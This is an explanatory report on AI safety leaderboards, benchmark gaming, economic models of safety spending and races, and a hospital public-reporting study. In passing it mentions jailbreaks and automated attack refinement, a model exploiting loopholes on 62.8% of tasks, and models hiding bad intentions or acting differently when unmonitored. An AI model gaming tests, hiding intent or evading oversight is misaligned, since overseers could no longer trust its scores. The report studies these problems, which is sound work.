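# Safety leaderboards, corporate safety budgets and the use of benchmark results in marketing

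## What safety leaderboards are and why they might change spending

An AI safety leaderboard is a public ranking of artificial intelligence models by their results on safety tests. Most of these tests check whether a model will help with something dangerous or illegal, such as building a weapon, and whether people can trick it into doing so. University groups, nonprofits and companies that sell AI testing publish these rankings. Many of them also hope to increase spending on safety. They reason that if the whole industry accepted a common score, the companies that train AI models (developers) would compete on it.

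A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. It doesn't produce a ranking until someone tests models on it and compares their results. For example, in July 2026 the data-science platform Zindi and its partner GSMA released 4,216 safety tests in eight African languages but published no results for any model, according to Tech.Africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. A common result on a safety benchmark is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils, so a lower rate is safer. A low rate shows that the model resisted most of the test requests as they were worded, but not how it would handle requests that nobody tried.

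A safety leaderboard puts models' safety test results side by side. Scale AI's *Fortress* ranks models on more than 1,000 expert-written prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime. It also lists how often each model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. A model can rank first and still be unsafe, because the ranking only shows how it did on the test compared with the others.

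Company scorecards grade firms' safety practices, policies and disclosures rather than their models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is one example. Another, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored the published safety plans of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted in part from nuclear power, aviation and finance. A scorecard can reveal a missing plan or a vague promise, but it is much weaker evidence of whether staff follow the plan or how the company's models behave.

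A safety budget is the money, staff and computing power that a company devotes to making its systems safe, including through research, testing, safeguards and monitoring. It measures effort, which can go to the wrong problems. Safety spending is also hard to separate from other spending, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, helps both safety and sales.

### From a score to a budget

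For a leaderboard to raise safety budgets and thereby make AI safer, roughly six things have to happen.

1. Testers measure safety in one accepted way. The measure has to track real danger closely, or developers can raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure (gaming).
2. Results become comparable. All the important models face the same test under the same conditions, including models that would do badly, and the gaps between them exceed the noise.
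3. Customers, journalists, investors, staff or regulators notice. They have to see the ranking in time to act on it, and understand it.
4. A low rank costs the company something, perhaps a contract, a recruit or an easy ride from a regulator. A buyer who reads the ranking and picks the more capable model anyway imposes no cost.
5. Managers move money to safety. They might dispute the test instead, or shift staff from safety problems that nobody ranks to ones that somebody does, which leaves the total where it was.
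6. The money makes systems safer. That requires problems that more spending can solve, and managers who resist safetywashing, which means presenting general capability gains or superficial measures as progress in safety.

Evidence about one step is weak evidence about the others. A survey in which buyers say they care about safety can help show whether anyone notices, and perhaps whether a low rank hurts, but not how managers respond. Even when a safety budget grows after a bad grade, a new law or a scandal in the same months could explain the growth. Researchers call such a rival cause a confounder. The best way around confounders is to study natural experiments, which are real events, such as a disclosure law, that affect some firms and not others.

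A leaderboard could also make models safer without the market pressure its supporters have in mind, and possibly without a larger safety budget. Engineers can use a test to find and fix faults even if no customer sees the score, and a regulator can require a passing grade.

### Who has made the case

The clearest early statement came from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and researchers that grew out of MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI systems begun in 2018. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, April 2024) listed three long-term goals: to help assess safety, to track it over time, and to "create incentives to improve safety". It also credited MLPerf with helping to drive an almost 50-fold improvement in system speed.

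That precedent seems weaker than it looks. Buyers wanted faster systems, and speed saves them money from the first day, so manufacturers had good reason to compete on speed before anyone ranked them. Safety is different because much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who never bought it.

According to the incentive argument, a developer that cares only about prestige and revenue will do just enough safety work to keep its customers' trust. It will prefer a weak benchmark, or none, because a good one would force it to spend more. A developer that wants its models to be both impressive and safe will invest in safety to the extent that outsiders count safety as part of being impressive. A respected benchmark changes what outsiders count as impressive. But the same reasoning implies that developers won't volunteer to build tests that embarrass them, so good benchmarks will be scarce.

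Some supporters think even a flawed contest would help, since it would build up safety teams and know-how. This is plausible for crude failures, but less so when a model could learn to hide the behaviour being tested for, because managers could then use the high score to dismiss real concerns.

In November 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford made a more modest case in *HELM Safety*, calling public reporting of standardized safety evaluations "vital for understanding the risks of language models". They observed that developers already reported capability results in fairly standard form but reported safety results inconsistently. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but only 12 had been used in evaluations of state-of-the-art models by March 2024.

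The Stanford group therefore ran 24 models through five existing benchmarks, covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Two AI models judged the answers on four of the benchmarks; the fifth was multiple choice. Each model's overall score was its average across all five, from 0 to 1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, but Kaiyom and colleagues warned that they could not call any model safe and that the best performers were still very likely to behave unsafely.

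In a side experiment, they tested nine models with machine-generated attack text added to the harmful requests. Scores fell by 25.9 percent on average, but some models lost more than others, so which model ranked as safer could depend on whether the test included attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than the smaller GPT-4o mini on the plain requests (0.898 to 0.849) but lower under attack (0.602 to 0.765).

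HELM Safety promised better evidence for policy but did not predict that companies would spend more on safety. MLCommons has made stronger claims. When it added French to its benchmark in February 2025, its executive director, Rebecca Weiss, said that companies adopting AI "have no common, trusted means of comparing model risk". In the same statement, carried in TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, she described independent benchmarking as "proven to reduce product risk", without citing a study.

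The newest version of the argument dates from December 2026, when the testing company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes for a "race to the top" on safety, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

### How AILuminate works

The MLCommons benchmark, AILuminate, is the most serious attempt so far at a common standard for measuring safety. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how version 1.0, released in December 2024, was built. The benchmark covers 12 hazards, from violent crime and weapons of mass destruction to privacy, defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. Each hazard has 1,000 practice prompts, which developers can use to find faults, and 1,000 official prompts, which MLCommons keeps secret so that nobody can tune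 a model to them. Half the prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright, and the rest imitate someone who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

A panel of AI models then labels each answer as violating the rules or not, and people check a small sample. MLCommons keeps the make-up of the panel secret too. A developer with a copy of the panel could use it to filter its model's answers and get a perfect score even if the system weren't perfectly safe.

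The score S is the percentage of answers that violate the rules:

S = (violating answers ÷ all answers) × 100%

Most grades depend on a ratio, S* = S(model) ÷ S(reference). For the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that anyone can download and that have under 15 billion parameters (a measure of size), and uses the worse of their two scores. The last column below shows what the thresholds would mean if the reference gave violating answers to 240 of the 12,000 official prompts, a 2% rate invented for illustration.

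| Grade | Rule | Violating answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S at most 0.1% | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | S* at most 0.5 | 13 to 120 |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 720 or more |

As small open models improve, the reference gets stricter, so a company that doesn't improve its system can lose a grade. This gives companies some incentive to keep working on safety. But the bands are wide. In the example, a developer that cut its violating answers from 110 to 20 would stay at Very Good, so the effort would not improve its headline grade. No system tested at the launch earned the top grade.

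The grades are also noisy. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the panel to avoid passing unsafe answers, so it often flags safe ones. The reference models' scores have the same bias, which cancels much of the error, but a system's margin of error can still span more than one grade. Version 1.0 tests single questions in English, with no follow-up and no expert attacker. In a preliminary study for the project, the French company PRISM Eval refined its attack prompts automatically and raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

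By 2026 MLCommons had benchmarked 109 models, according to its page *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. It publishes grades for English and French. Its companion test for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) is still a draft. For that test MLCommons mainly tests models that anyone can download and withholds their names, so no company risks losing customers over the results. A standard for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, was also a draft in February 2026. Agents have since become a main use of AI, and the finished part of AILuminate doesn't cover them.

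Leading models receive similar safety grades. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists several as Very Good or Good in normal use, though every model tested was less safe under jailbreak attempts. If most of the models a buyer is seriously considering hold one of two neighbouring grades, the buyer has little reason to choose between them by grade.

In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It plans to offer pre-release model testing as a service and a simple risk label for managers who buy AI. Both seem intended to get deployers, the companies that build products on a developer's model, to notice safety scores and act on them. The announcement gave no evidence that any buyer had yet chosen a product because of its label.

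### Whether the industry has accepted a scoreboard

On the evidence to date, AILuminate has not gained general acceptance, which would mean something like developers routinely reporting its score with each new model and customers asking for it. People from many organisations have worked on the benchmark, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but wide participation is not the same as acceptance. In September 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) still described outside evaluators working without a uniform set of rules.

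Competing safety rankings keep appearing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026), for example, compares four models' safeguards. The rankings measure different things, so a company can do well on one measure and badly on another. On Gray Swan's tracker, two of Google's Gemini 4 models were the hardest to hijack with instructions hidden in outside text, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. In a test of whether models exploit loopholes to score well, another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so on 62.8% of the tasks. A buyer looking for the safest developer would have to decide which of these risks mattered more.

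A test also becomes less useful once it is widely used. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry benchmark with a US government institute, told FedScoop in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Scale had retired an earlier safety leaderboard, *Adversarial Robustness*, by January 2025. An industry standard has to stay in place long enough for buyers to learn to trust it, and safety tests have tended to become outdated sooner than that. Keeping prompts secret and replacing tests regularly helps, but it makes the tests less open and their results harder to compare over the years.

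A developer may well distrust a benchmark built by a rival, or by outsiders who don't understand its systems. Designing the benchmark together addresses that worry, and companies that helped choose the rules will find it harder to dismiss a poor grade. AILuminate's working group settled design questions, such as which hazards to cover, by consensus. Its main authors included employees of NVIDIA and Meta, and one of its three chairs worked at Google.

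The drawback is that the companies being graded help decide what counts as failure, and consensus tends to favour hazards that everyone already agrees to guard against. Companies that sponsored the work could choose whether to appear in the first results, and MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes vendors helping to pick which of their own models to test. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish unofficial results, which prevents companies from advertising flattering scores they produced themselves but also prevents critics from publishing their own.

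None of this shows that anyone manipulated the grades. MLCommons chose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the first round because of public interest, whether or not they paid. It also reserves the right to ban developers that break its rules, for instance by tuning a model to refuse whole test topics. Still, readers can't easily tell whether a hazard was left out because it was hard to test or because it was awkward for the participants.

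Nominal independence doesn't fully solve the problem. Gray Swan (2026) pays for its public evaluations itself, controls the findings and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. But it also does private testing for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as Forbes reported in *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Eleven system cards mention the company's work. Developers publish these documents with a model to report its abilities, risks and test results. Gray Swan does let others examine its data, which is a real safeguard.

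Government testers depend less on developers' fees. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give US and UK agencies their models for testing before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. But when Britain's institute reported results for five models in 2024, it did not name them, so customers could not punish any company that did badly.

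## What economic models predict, and one test on leaderboard data

A low place on a safety leaderboard will lead a company to spend more on safety only if a better place is worth more than it costs to reach. Economists and computer scientists have begun to model such choices, mostly in papers from 2026. These papers deal with capability rankings, supply chains and races to build the most powerful AI, but none models a safety leaderboard, so their conclusions may not all apply to one.

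### How a ranking divides a developer's spending

The model that fits best comes from Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. They imagine N developers whose models people compare in pairs, one category at a time (coding, mathematics and so on). Each developer divides its investment among the categories so as to win as many comparisons as possible, after subtracting what the investment costs. Developer i's payoff is

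uᵢ = 1/(N − 1) × Σⱼ Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − c(xᵢ)

Here θᵢₖ is developer i's score in category k, which depends on its investment, and j stands for each of its rivals in turn. The function σ turns a gap in scores into a probability of winning, which is one half when the scores are equal and close to 1 when i's score is far higher. The last term is the cost of i's total investment, xᵢ. The weights wₖ add up to 1 and set how much a win in each category counts.

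Raman and colleagues treat the weights as something evaluators choose and suggest that evaluators could use them to steer developers. That seems a little optimistic. A leaderboard's makers control the formula for the overall score, but developers care about how much business, prestige or regulatory goodwill a win brings, and customers and regulators decide that. If nobody consults a safety leaderboard, its weight is close to zero however well its makers built it.

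An invented example, not one from the paper, shows how much the weight matters. Two identical developers compete in two categories, safety and capability. The win probability follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Investing x units in a category produces a score of log(1 + x), so each unit adds less than the one before, and every unit costs 0.05.

Because the developers are identical, they end up level. At that point a small rise in one developer's score raises its chance of winning by a quarter as much, and one more unit of investment raises the score by about 1/(1 + x). Each developer therefore keeps investing in a category until the gain from a little more equals the cost:

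w × 1/4 × 1/(1 + x) = 0.05, which gives x = w/0.2 − 1

If that number is negative, the developer invests nothing. The last column of the table allows for gaming, which comes in below.

| Weight on safety | Real safety work (units) | Capability work (units) | Safety share of spending | Spending labelled safety if gaming is possible (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 17% | 1, none of it real |
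| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 2, none of it real |

In this model, safety gets no spending until it carries more than a fifth of the total weight, because below that the first unit doesn't pay for itself. If each unit cost half as much, the threshold would be a tenth. Above the threshold, all the new safety money comes out of capability work and total spending stays at 3 units, because the weights are set to add up to 1. Safety spending could grow without capability spending shrinking if a safety ranking brought in new rewards, such as contracts from hospitals that would otherwise have bought no AI.

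The two developers also stay tied throughout, each winning half the comparisons. A customer who looked only at their ranks would see no change, even though both had become safer.

Now suppose a developer can also raise its safety score by gaming, for instance by training its model to recognise the style of the test's prompts. Each unit spent on gaming raises the score as much as two units spent on real safety work. Because points from either source count the same, the developer spends all the money on gaming. At a weight of 0.3, spending labelled safety doubles from 0.5 units to 1, while real safety investment falls from 0.5 to zero. Anyone tracking the company's safety budget and safety score would see both rise.

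This is an extreme case because gaming and real work are perfect substitutes. If each had its own diminishing returns and the two scores were added together, the developers would do both, with 1 unit of gaming on top of the original 0.5 units of real work. So a test that can be gamed can still lead developers to do real safety work, as long as that work remains one of the easier ways to gain the next point.

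Developers that aren't identical may invest in different things. Raman and colleagues give an example with two equally weighted categories, in which each developer is four times as productive in a different one. Each invests only in its stronger category. If one category were safety, one developer would invest only in safety and its rival would invest nothing in it. That might suit customers, who could choose between them, but it would do little for other people harmed by the less safe model.

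### Catching up on LM Arena

Raman and colleagues then looked for similar patterns in data from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Their data run from March 2024 to September 2026 and cover 12 developers and 106 releases in which a new model replaced the developer's previous best. In each of eight categories, they compared how far the old model had trailed the best rival with how much the new model improved.

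Developers improved more where they had been further behind. The coefficient was 0.48, so a gap 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

The catching up looks real, although noise in the ratings could produce such a pattern by itself. If an old model's rating is too low by chance, both the gap and the later improvement will look too large. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and the estimate barely changed (from 0.487 to 0.480). They also split 116,257 individual votes into random halves and rated the same models on each half, which showed that noise alone would yield a coefficient of only about 0.1.

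The paper does not claim that the leaderboard caused the faster improvement. A developer can trail because its own model is weak or because a rival's is unusually strong. Raman and colleagues separated the two and found that faster improvement was associated with the developer's own weakness, but found no evidence of a link with a rival's strength. This is roughly what one would expect if developers found their weakest areas easiest to fix, which might be true even if LM Arena didn't exist.

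The eight categories are coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, multi-turn conversations and English. None concerns safety, and users notice and like good performance in all of them. The result is some evidence that developers repair weaknesses their customers can see, but very little evidence about whether they repair weaknesses that mostly hurt other people.

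The same analysis would be worth running on safety scores, but it needs several models from each developer, tested on a benchmark that stays in use for years.

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one also shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Smaller gaps could help a safety leaderboard, since a buyer who finds several models about equally capable can choose the safest without giving up much capability. But with smaller gaps, a small boost to a score can also move a model up several places, which makes gaming the leaderboard more tempting.

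### Why a ranking may never settle

That temptation is the subject of a model by Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*. Each AI model in it has a fixed underlying quality that the leaderboard's designer can't see. Its developer can add effort, such as extra training on similar questions, that raises its score on one benchmark and does nothing else. The developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of that effort:

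Uᵢ = R(rank of i) − c(eᵢ)

Chen and colleagues ask whether this contest has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no developer would gain by changing only its own. They first prove that better models rank above worse ones in any equilibrium, assuming that a weaker model's disadvantage doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

The rest of the argument starts with the developer in last place, which gains nothing from effort that leaves it last and so makes none. The developer just above it has a better model and stays ahead without effort, so it makes none either. Repeating this step up to the top shows that the only possible equilibrium is one in which no developer makes any effort.

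But if nobody is making an effort and two models are close, the lower one can overtake cheaply. Whenever the reward for moving up a place exceeds the cost of overtaking, some developer will do it, and the only candidate for an equilibrium collapses. The result is an arms race in which developers keep spending to gain or defend a place, and an outsider can't tell how much of any score is quality and how much is preparation. (The proof leaves out strategies in which developers choose at random.)

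A model can overtake another on a leaderboard with very little extra training. Chen and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, on material for a common-sense test called Winogrande, and fitted curves to the results. They estimated that 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking.

Their remedy is tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same training on the benchmark's task before scoring it. Extra training helps less and less, so models that have already had some are hard to improve further. After 3,000 steps of common training, a developer would need an estimated 384,668 more to change the ranking. That figure extrapolates far beyond the training runs, but it is clear enough that common training makes the ranking harder to change. Once overtaking a rival costs more than it earns, developers return to the equilibrium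 in which nobody games the test and the ranking reflects quality.

#### Whether the remedy could work for safety scores

Parts of it would transfer easily. An evaluator could write good answers to AILuminate's practice prompts and train every model on them, but the resulting score would be hard to interpret.

Extra training on test-like questions distracts from what an evaluator wants to measure with a mathematics test, but training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a large part of what makes it safe. Customers use the model as the developer sells it, so a score taken after the evaluator's extra training would not describe the product they use.

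Tune-before-test would also remove much of developers' incentive to spend on the benchmark's task. In the equilibrium it restores, they spend nothing extra on that task, because the evaluator tunes every model for it before testing. This is welcome if the spending was gaming, but supporters of safety leaderboards want developers to do more safety training, and tune-before-test would stop rewarding them for it.

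The theory's assumptions also fit safety less well. It assumes that models differ in a single underlying quality and that better models score higher after equal preparation. Safety may not be one quality, as the Gemini models' mixed results on Gray Swan's tests suggest. The theory also treats quality as fixed, so it can show how to rank models correctly but not whether ranking them leads anyone to build a better one.

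Developers would also have to let evaluators train their most valuable models. This training wouldn't affect the many safeguards outside the model, such as filters and account monitoring.

A more modest use seems promising, in which an evaluator publishes two scores for each model, one as sold and one after common training. If a model's lead vanished in the second score, a small amount of training would evidently be enough for other models to match it. Buyers would still want the first score. The comparison couldn't separate honest safety training from gaming, since common training can erase the effects of both.

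Giving developers grades instead of ranks is another way to avoid the arms race, which depends on rewards for rank, where one developer can rise only if another falls. Any number of developers can hold the same grade, so a company that has reached one doesn't need to outscore its rivals. The drawback, as with AILuminate's wide bands, is that developers have less incentive to improve within a grade.

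### Work that the score leaves out

In Chen and colleagues' model, all effort is gaming. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) lets contestants choose between two kinds of effort. Creative effort draws on a contestant's expertise and improves the work, while mechanistic effort is routine and mostly raises the score. An earlier version, *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, applied the same idea to machine-learning benchmarks in general.

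Qiu and colleagues find that competition pushes weaker contestants, but not stronger ones, to put more into mechanistic effort than they would working alone. To test the theory, they had a language model count the techniques in nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Stronger contestants used clearly more creative techniques than weaker ones but about the same number of mechanistic ones.

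If companies behave like Kaggle contestants, which is very uncertain, most gaming of a safety leaderboard would come from the developers that are worst at safety, the ones it is most important to expose.

The two papers reach different conclusions about prizes. Qiu and colleagues prove that steeper rewards for the top places increase creative effort and reduce manipulation. In Chen and colleagues' model, a large gap in reward between neighbouring ranks sets off the arms race. The difference depends on what effort can achieve. A bigger prize leads to more inflated scores if effort can only raise the score, but it attracts developers that know how to improve the product if effort can do that too.

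Making a safety ranking matter more is a better idea for some problems than for others. Developers know how to train a model to refuse crude requests for help with a crime, and a prize for doing so would probably fund real work. Nobody has an equally reliable way to stop a model from hiding bad intentions, so a prize for scoring well on that would be riskier.

Qiu and colleagues add that once AI makes mechanistic effort easy enough, everyone relies on it, and it is no longer possible to tell from scores who is good. They are writing about job applicants, but AI can also generate imitation test prompts with suitable refusals, which would make a safety benchmark easier to game.

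Some valuable work doesn't affect any score. Qiu and colleagues build on a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who studied workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A strong bonus for the measurable task draws effort away from the others if time spent on one task leaves less for the rest. An employer who cares about all the tasks may then do better to pay a flat wage. The usual example is a teacher who is paid by pupils' test results and stops teaching whatever the test doesn't cover.

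For an AI developer, the measurable task might be refusing harmful requests. Protecting a model from theft, or investigating whether it behaves differently when its inputs suggest it is unmonitored, is much harder to score. In the invented example above, every unit of work cost 0.05 however much a developer bought, so ranking one safety task wouldn't have affected work on another. Real companies can't hire experienced safety researchers that easily. If a company has ten of them and moves four to the ranked test, four fewer people work on the unranked problems, even though the safety budget stays the same.

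This matters only for a company that was already doing unranked safety work, out of conviction or fear of an accident, because a company that did none has no effort to divert. A narrow leaderboard could therefore improve the most careless developers while distracting the most careful ones from unranked work.

### Whether more competition means more safety

In Raman and colleagues' model, the number of competitors makes no difference when the developers are identical, because each developer's payoff is an average over its rivals. Competition matters more in two other models, which at first seem to reach opposite conclusions.

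Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one developer that supplies a model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. The developer invests in safety and then bargains with each deployer over a fee. Next the deployers add safety training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. When a chatbot gives bad advice or abuses someone, the deployer pays, through fines or a damaged reputation. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

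c = a + b/n^β

where n is the amount of safety training behind its chatbot, b measures how much accidents cost a deployer whose model has had little training, and β how quickly training reduces them. The remaining costs, a, are those that training can't reduce. Each deployer tops up the developer's safety training until the total reaches

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of one more training example and A is the sensitivity of the deployer's profit to its costs. If the developer has already supplied that much, the deployer adds nothing.

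Competition enters the formulas through A. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Those sales benefit the deployer but not the industry, so each deployer invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. With five deployers, moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, the formulas give a target about 53% above the level that maximises joint profit.

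With the same numbers, though, going from two deployers to five lowers each one's safety target by about 17%, because each sells less and has less to protect. The developer invests more as the number of deployers rises, since one improvement serves them all.

The developer may still invest too little because it benefits from safety only through the fees it negotiates. If it has half the bargaining power and charges by subscription, it pays the whole cost of an improvement but keeps only half the gain. The deployers would be better off jointly paying it to do more, but each bargains separately.

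The other model, developed mainly at the University of Chicago, appears in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In the model, developers race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of mental work. Each developer divides fixed resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When more developers share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed.

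Once the number of companies passes a certain point, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had stayed in the race. As Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

| | Tsoy | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who competes | Deployers selling products built on one model | Developers trying to reach AGI first |
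| What success brings | Profit from sales | A very large prize for the winner |
| Who bears the harm | The deployer whose product failed | Everyone, whoever caused it |
| Where safety money comes from | Each company buys as much as pays for itself | A fixed pool, at the expense of speed |
| Effect of competition | Deployers spend more than is best for joint profit | A smaller share goes to safety |

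Who bears the harm probably matters most. Being careful is a competitive advantage if a careless company bears the harm from its own accidents. But if everyone bears it, a company that slows down gives up its chance at the prize and is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes. It also matters that companies in Tsoy's model aren't racing. Tsoy sketches a version with several developers and finds that rivalry lowers their fees but leaves safety investment unchanged.

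The two models can both be right about the same company, since Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. The company might spend more on preventing embarrassing chatbot answers, because customers punish those, and less on preventing a catastrophe, because a rival might develop the technology first. A leaderboard that mostly measures everyday failures would then show steady progress while the risk of catastrophe grew.

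Developers won't necessarily race, even when they could gain by being first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can make companies release AI too early, especially when their systems rely on similar technology. But companies may also wait too long, hoping to learn from what happens to a rival that goes first.

### Where public information about safety would enter

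Tsoy assumes that deployers know how much the developer has invested in safety when they bargain over fees. In practice, deployers mostly have to guess. A trustworthy public score would give them a better idea and let a careful developer charge more for its care. This is probably the best theoretical argument for a safety leaderboard, and it depends on deployers, rather than the general public, reading the results.

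Publicity could also raise b, the cost of accidents that safety training can prevent, which includes damage to a deployer's reputation. Doubling b would raise the deployers' target by about 41% if β = 1. A public register of actual accidents would affect b more directly than a leaderboard, which publicises test results. Publicity about accidents that training cannot prevent would make the whole business less profitable, so deployers would invest somewhat less in safety.

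The Chicago model describes a race with no customers to impress, so the information that would help is different from what would help in Tsoy's market. Information matters in this race because it can make a company's commitments convincing. If one company convincingly commits to slower and safer development, its rivals slow down too, according to the Harris School of Public Policy. A good score on a refusal test is poor evidence of such a commitment, because it reveals little about how the company divides its staff and computing power. An audited safety budget would be much better evidence.

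Rivals may also need to know how advanced the others' systems are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can either race ahead of what safety research can handle or keep pace with it. Under some conditions both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends largely on what each company expects the other to do. Keeping pace becomes easier when safety research moves faster, when the risk is higher and when the companies are more patient.

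*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites Fudenberg and Koh's finding, in a two-company model of this kind, that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. A safety leaderboard does little to solve this problem, and even a capability leaderboard can't show what a company hasn't yet released.

More openness about who is ahead could also backfire. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind in a simple race game tended to choose the unsafe option. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance, and the game was short and artificial. It also left out reputation, which safety leaderboards rely on, so it can't show whether a public safety grade would have deterred those players.

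## What public ratings did in other industries

Hospitals, restaurants, polluters and car makers have been publicly rated for decades, and researchers have studied how firms respond to a bad grade. None of the studies below measured how much money firms spent on safety. The closest is a study of Wisconsin hospitals, which counted the steps the hospitals took to improve and also measured how their patients fared.

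### Hospital reports in Wisconsin

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a cooperative of employers that buys health care around Madison, Wisconsin, published QualityCounts, a report on 24 hospitals. It rated each hospital's deaths and complications as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. The Alliance distributed the report as an insert in the local newspaper, and employers sent it to workers' homes. The report listed the best hospitals first, with a coloured band behind them, so readers could quickly see which had done well.

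Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, built an experiment around the report. They randomly divided Wisconsin's other 98 general hospitals into two groups. Hospitals in one group received a private report on their own performance, and the rest received no report. About nine months later, the researchers asked managers at all the hospitals what they were doing to improve. A follow-up, *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005), gives the hospitals' results after two years, which are in the last row of the table.

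| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in obstetrics (out of 7) | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in cardiac care (out of 4) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with poor obstetric scores that were working to reduce haemorrhage after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Hospitals with poor obstetric scores that still had them two years later | 1 of 8 | two-thirds of 15 | almost two-thirds of 12 |

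The most useful comparison for anyone designing a leaderboard is between the first two columns. Both groups of hospitals knew their own scores, but only one group's scores were made public. AI developers can already test their models in private, for instance on AILuminate's practice prompts. If they behave like Wisconsin's hospitals, private results will prompt some work and published results will prompt much more.

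The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers couldn't randomly assign hospitals to the public report, because the Alliance covered only its own region. The three groups were similar in size and past performance, but the Alliance had already pushed its hospitals to improve quality, which may have made them more responsive. The hospitals also reported their own activity counts, and managers whose hospitals had just received a bad public grade had a reason to inflate them. The haemorrhage figures come from only 34 hospitals.

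It's also unclear whether the hospitals did more improvement work in total. When Hibbard and colleagues asked where most of the effort had gone over the past year, all three groups gave similar answers, naming pain control, the use of restraints and preventing falls. The public report seems to have added work in the areas it graded without changing the hospitals' main priorities. The extra work may have been new, or it may have been too small to show up in such a broad question. The only new money the researchers mention is a fund the Alliance set up, which hospitals could apply to for improvement projects.

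The evidence on patients is a little weaker than the table suggests. Hospitals whose obstetric ratings improved had reported an average of 5.7 improvement activities, against 2.6 at those whose ratings stayed the same, so the work seems to have helped. But when Hibbard and colleagues adjusted for hospital size and for how variable the scores were, hospitals with public reports had improved about as much as those with private ones. The public group improved more only when they left out one large regional hospital, whose rating had fallen. Dropping a hospital after seeing its result is hard to defend, particularly a large one. So the study is fairly good evidence that publicity led to more improvement work, but weaker evidence that it improved care more than private feedback did.

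Hibbard and colleagues found no shift towards the better hospitals in 2,234 hospital stays before and after the report. Only 10% of the people who had come across the report used it to choose or recommend a hospital in the following two years, although almost half talked to someone about it. People who had come across the report also remembered it. Before it came out, 40% of people could correctly name a low-rated hospital. Among those who had come across it, 63% could do so straight afterwards and 46% could two years later.

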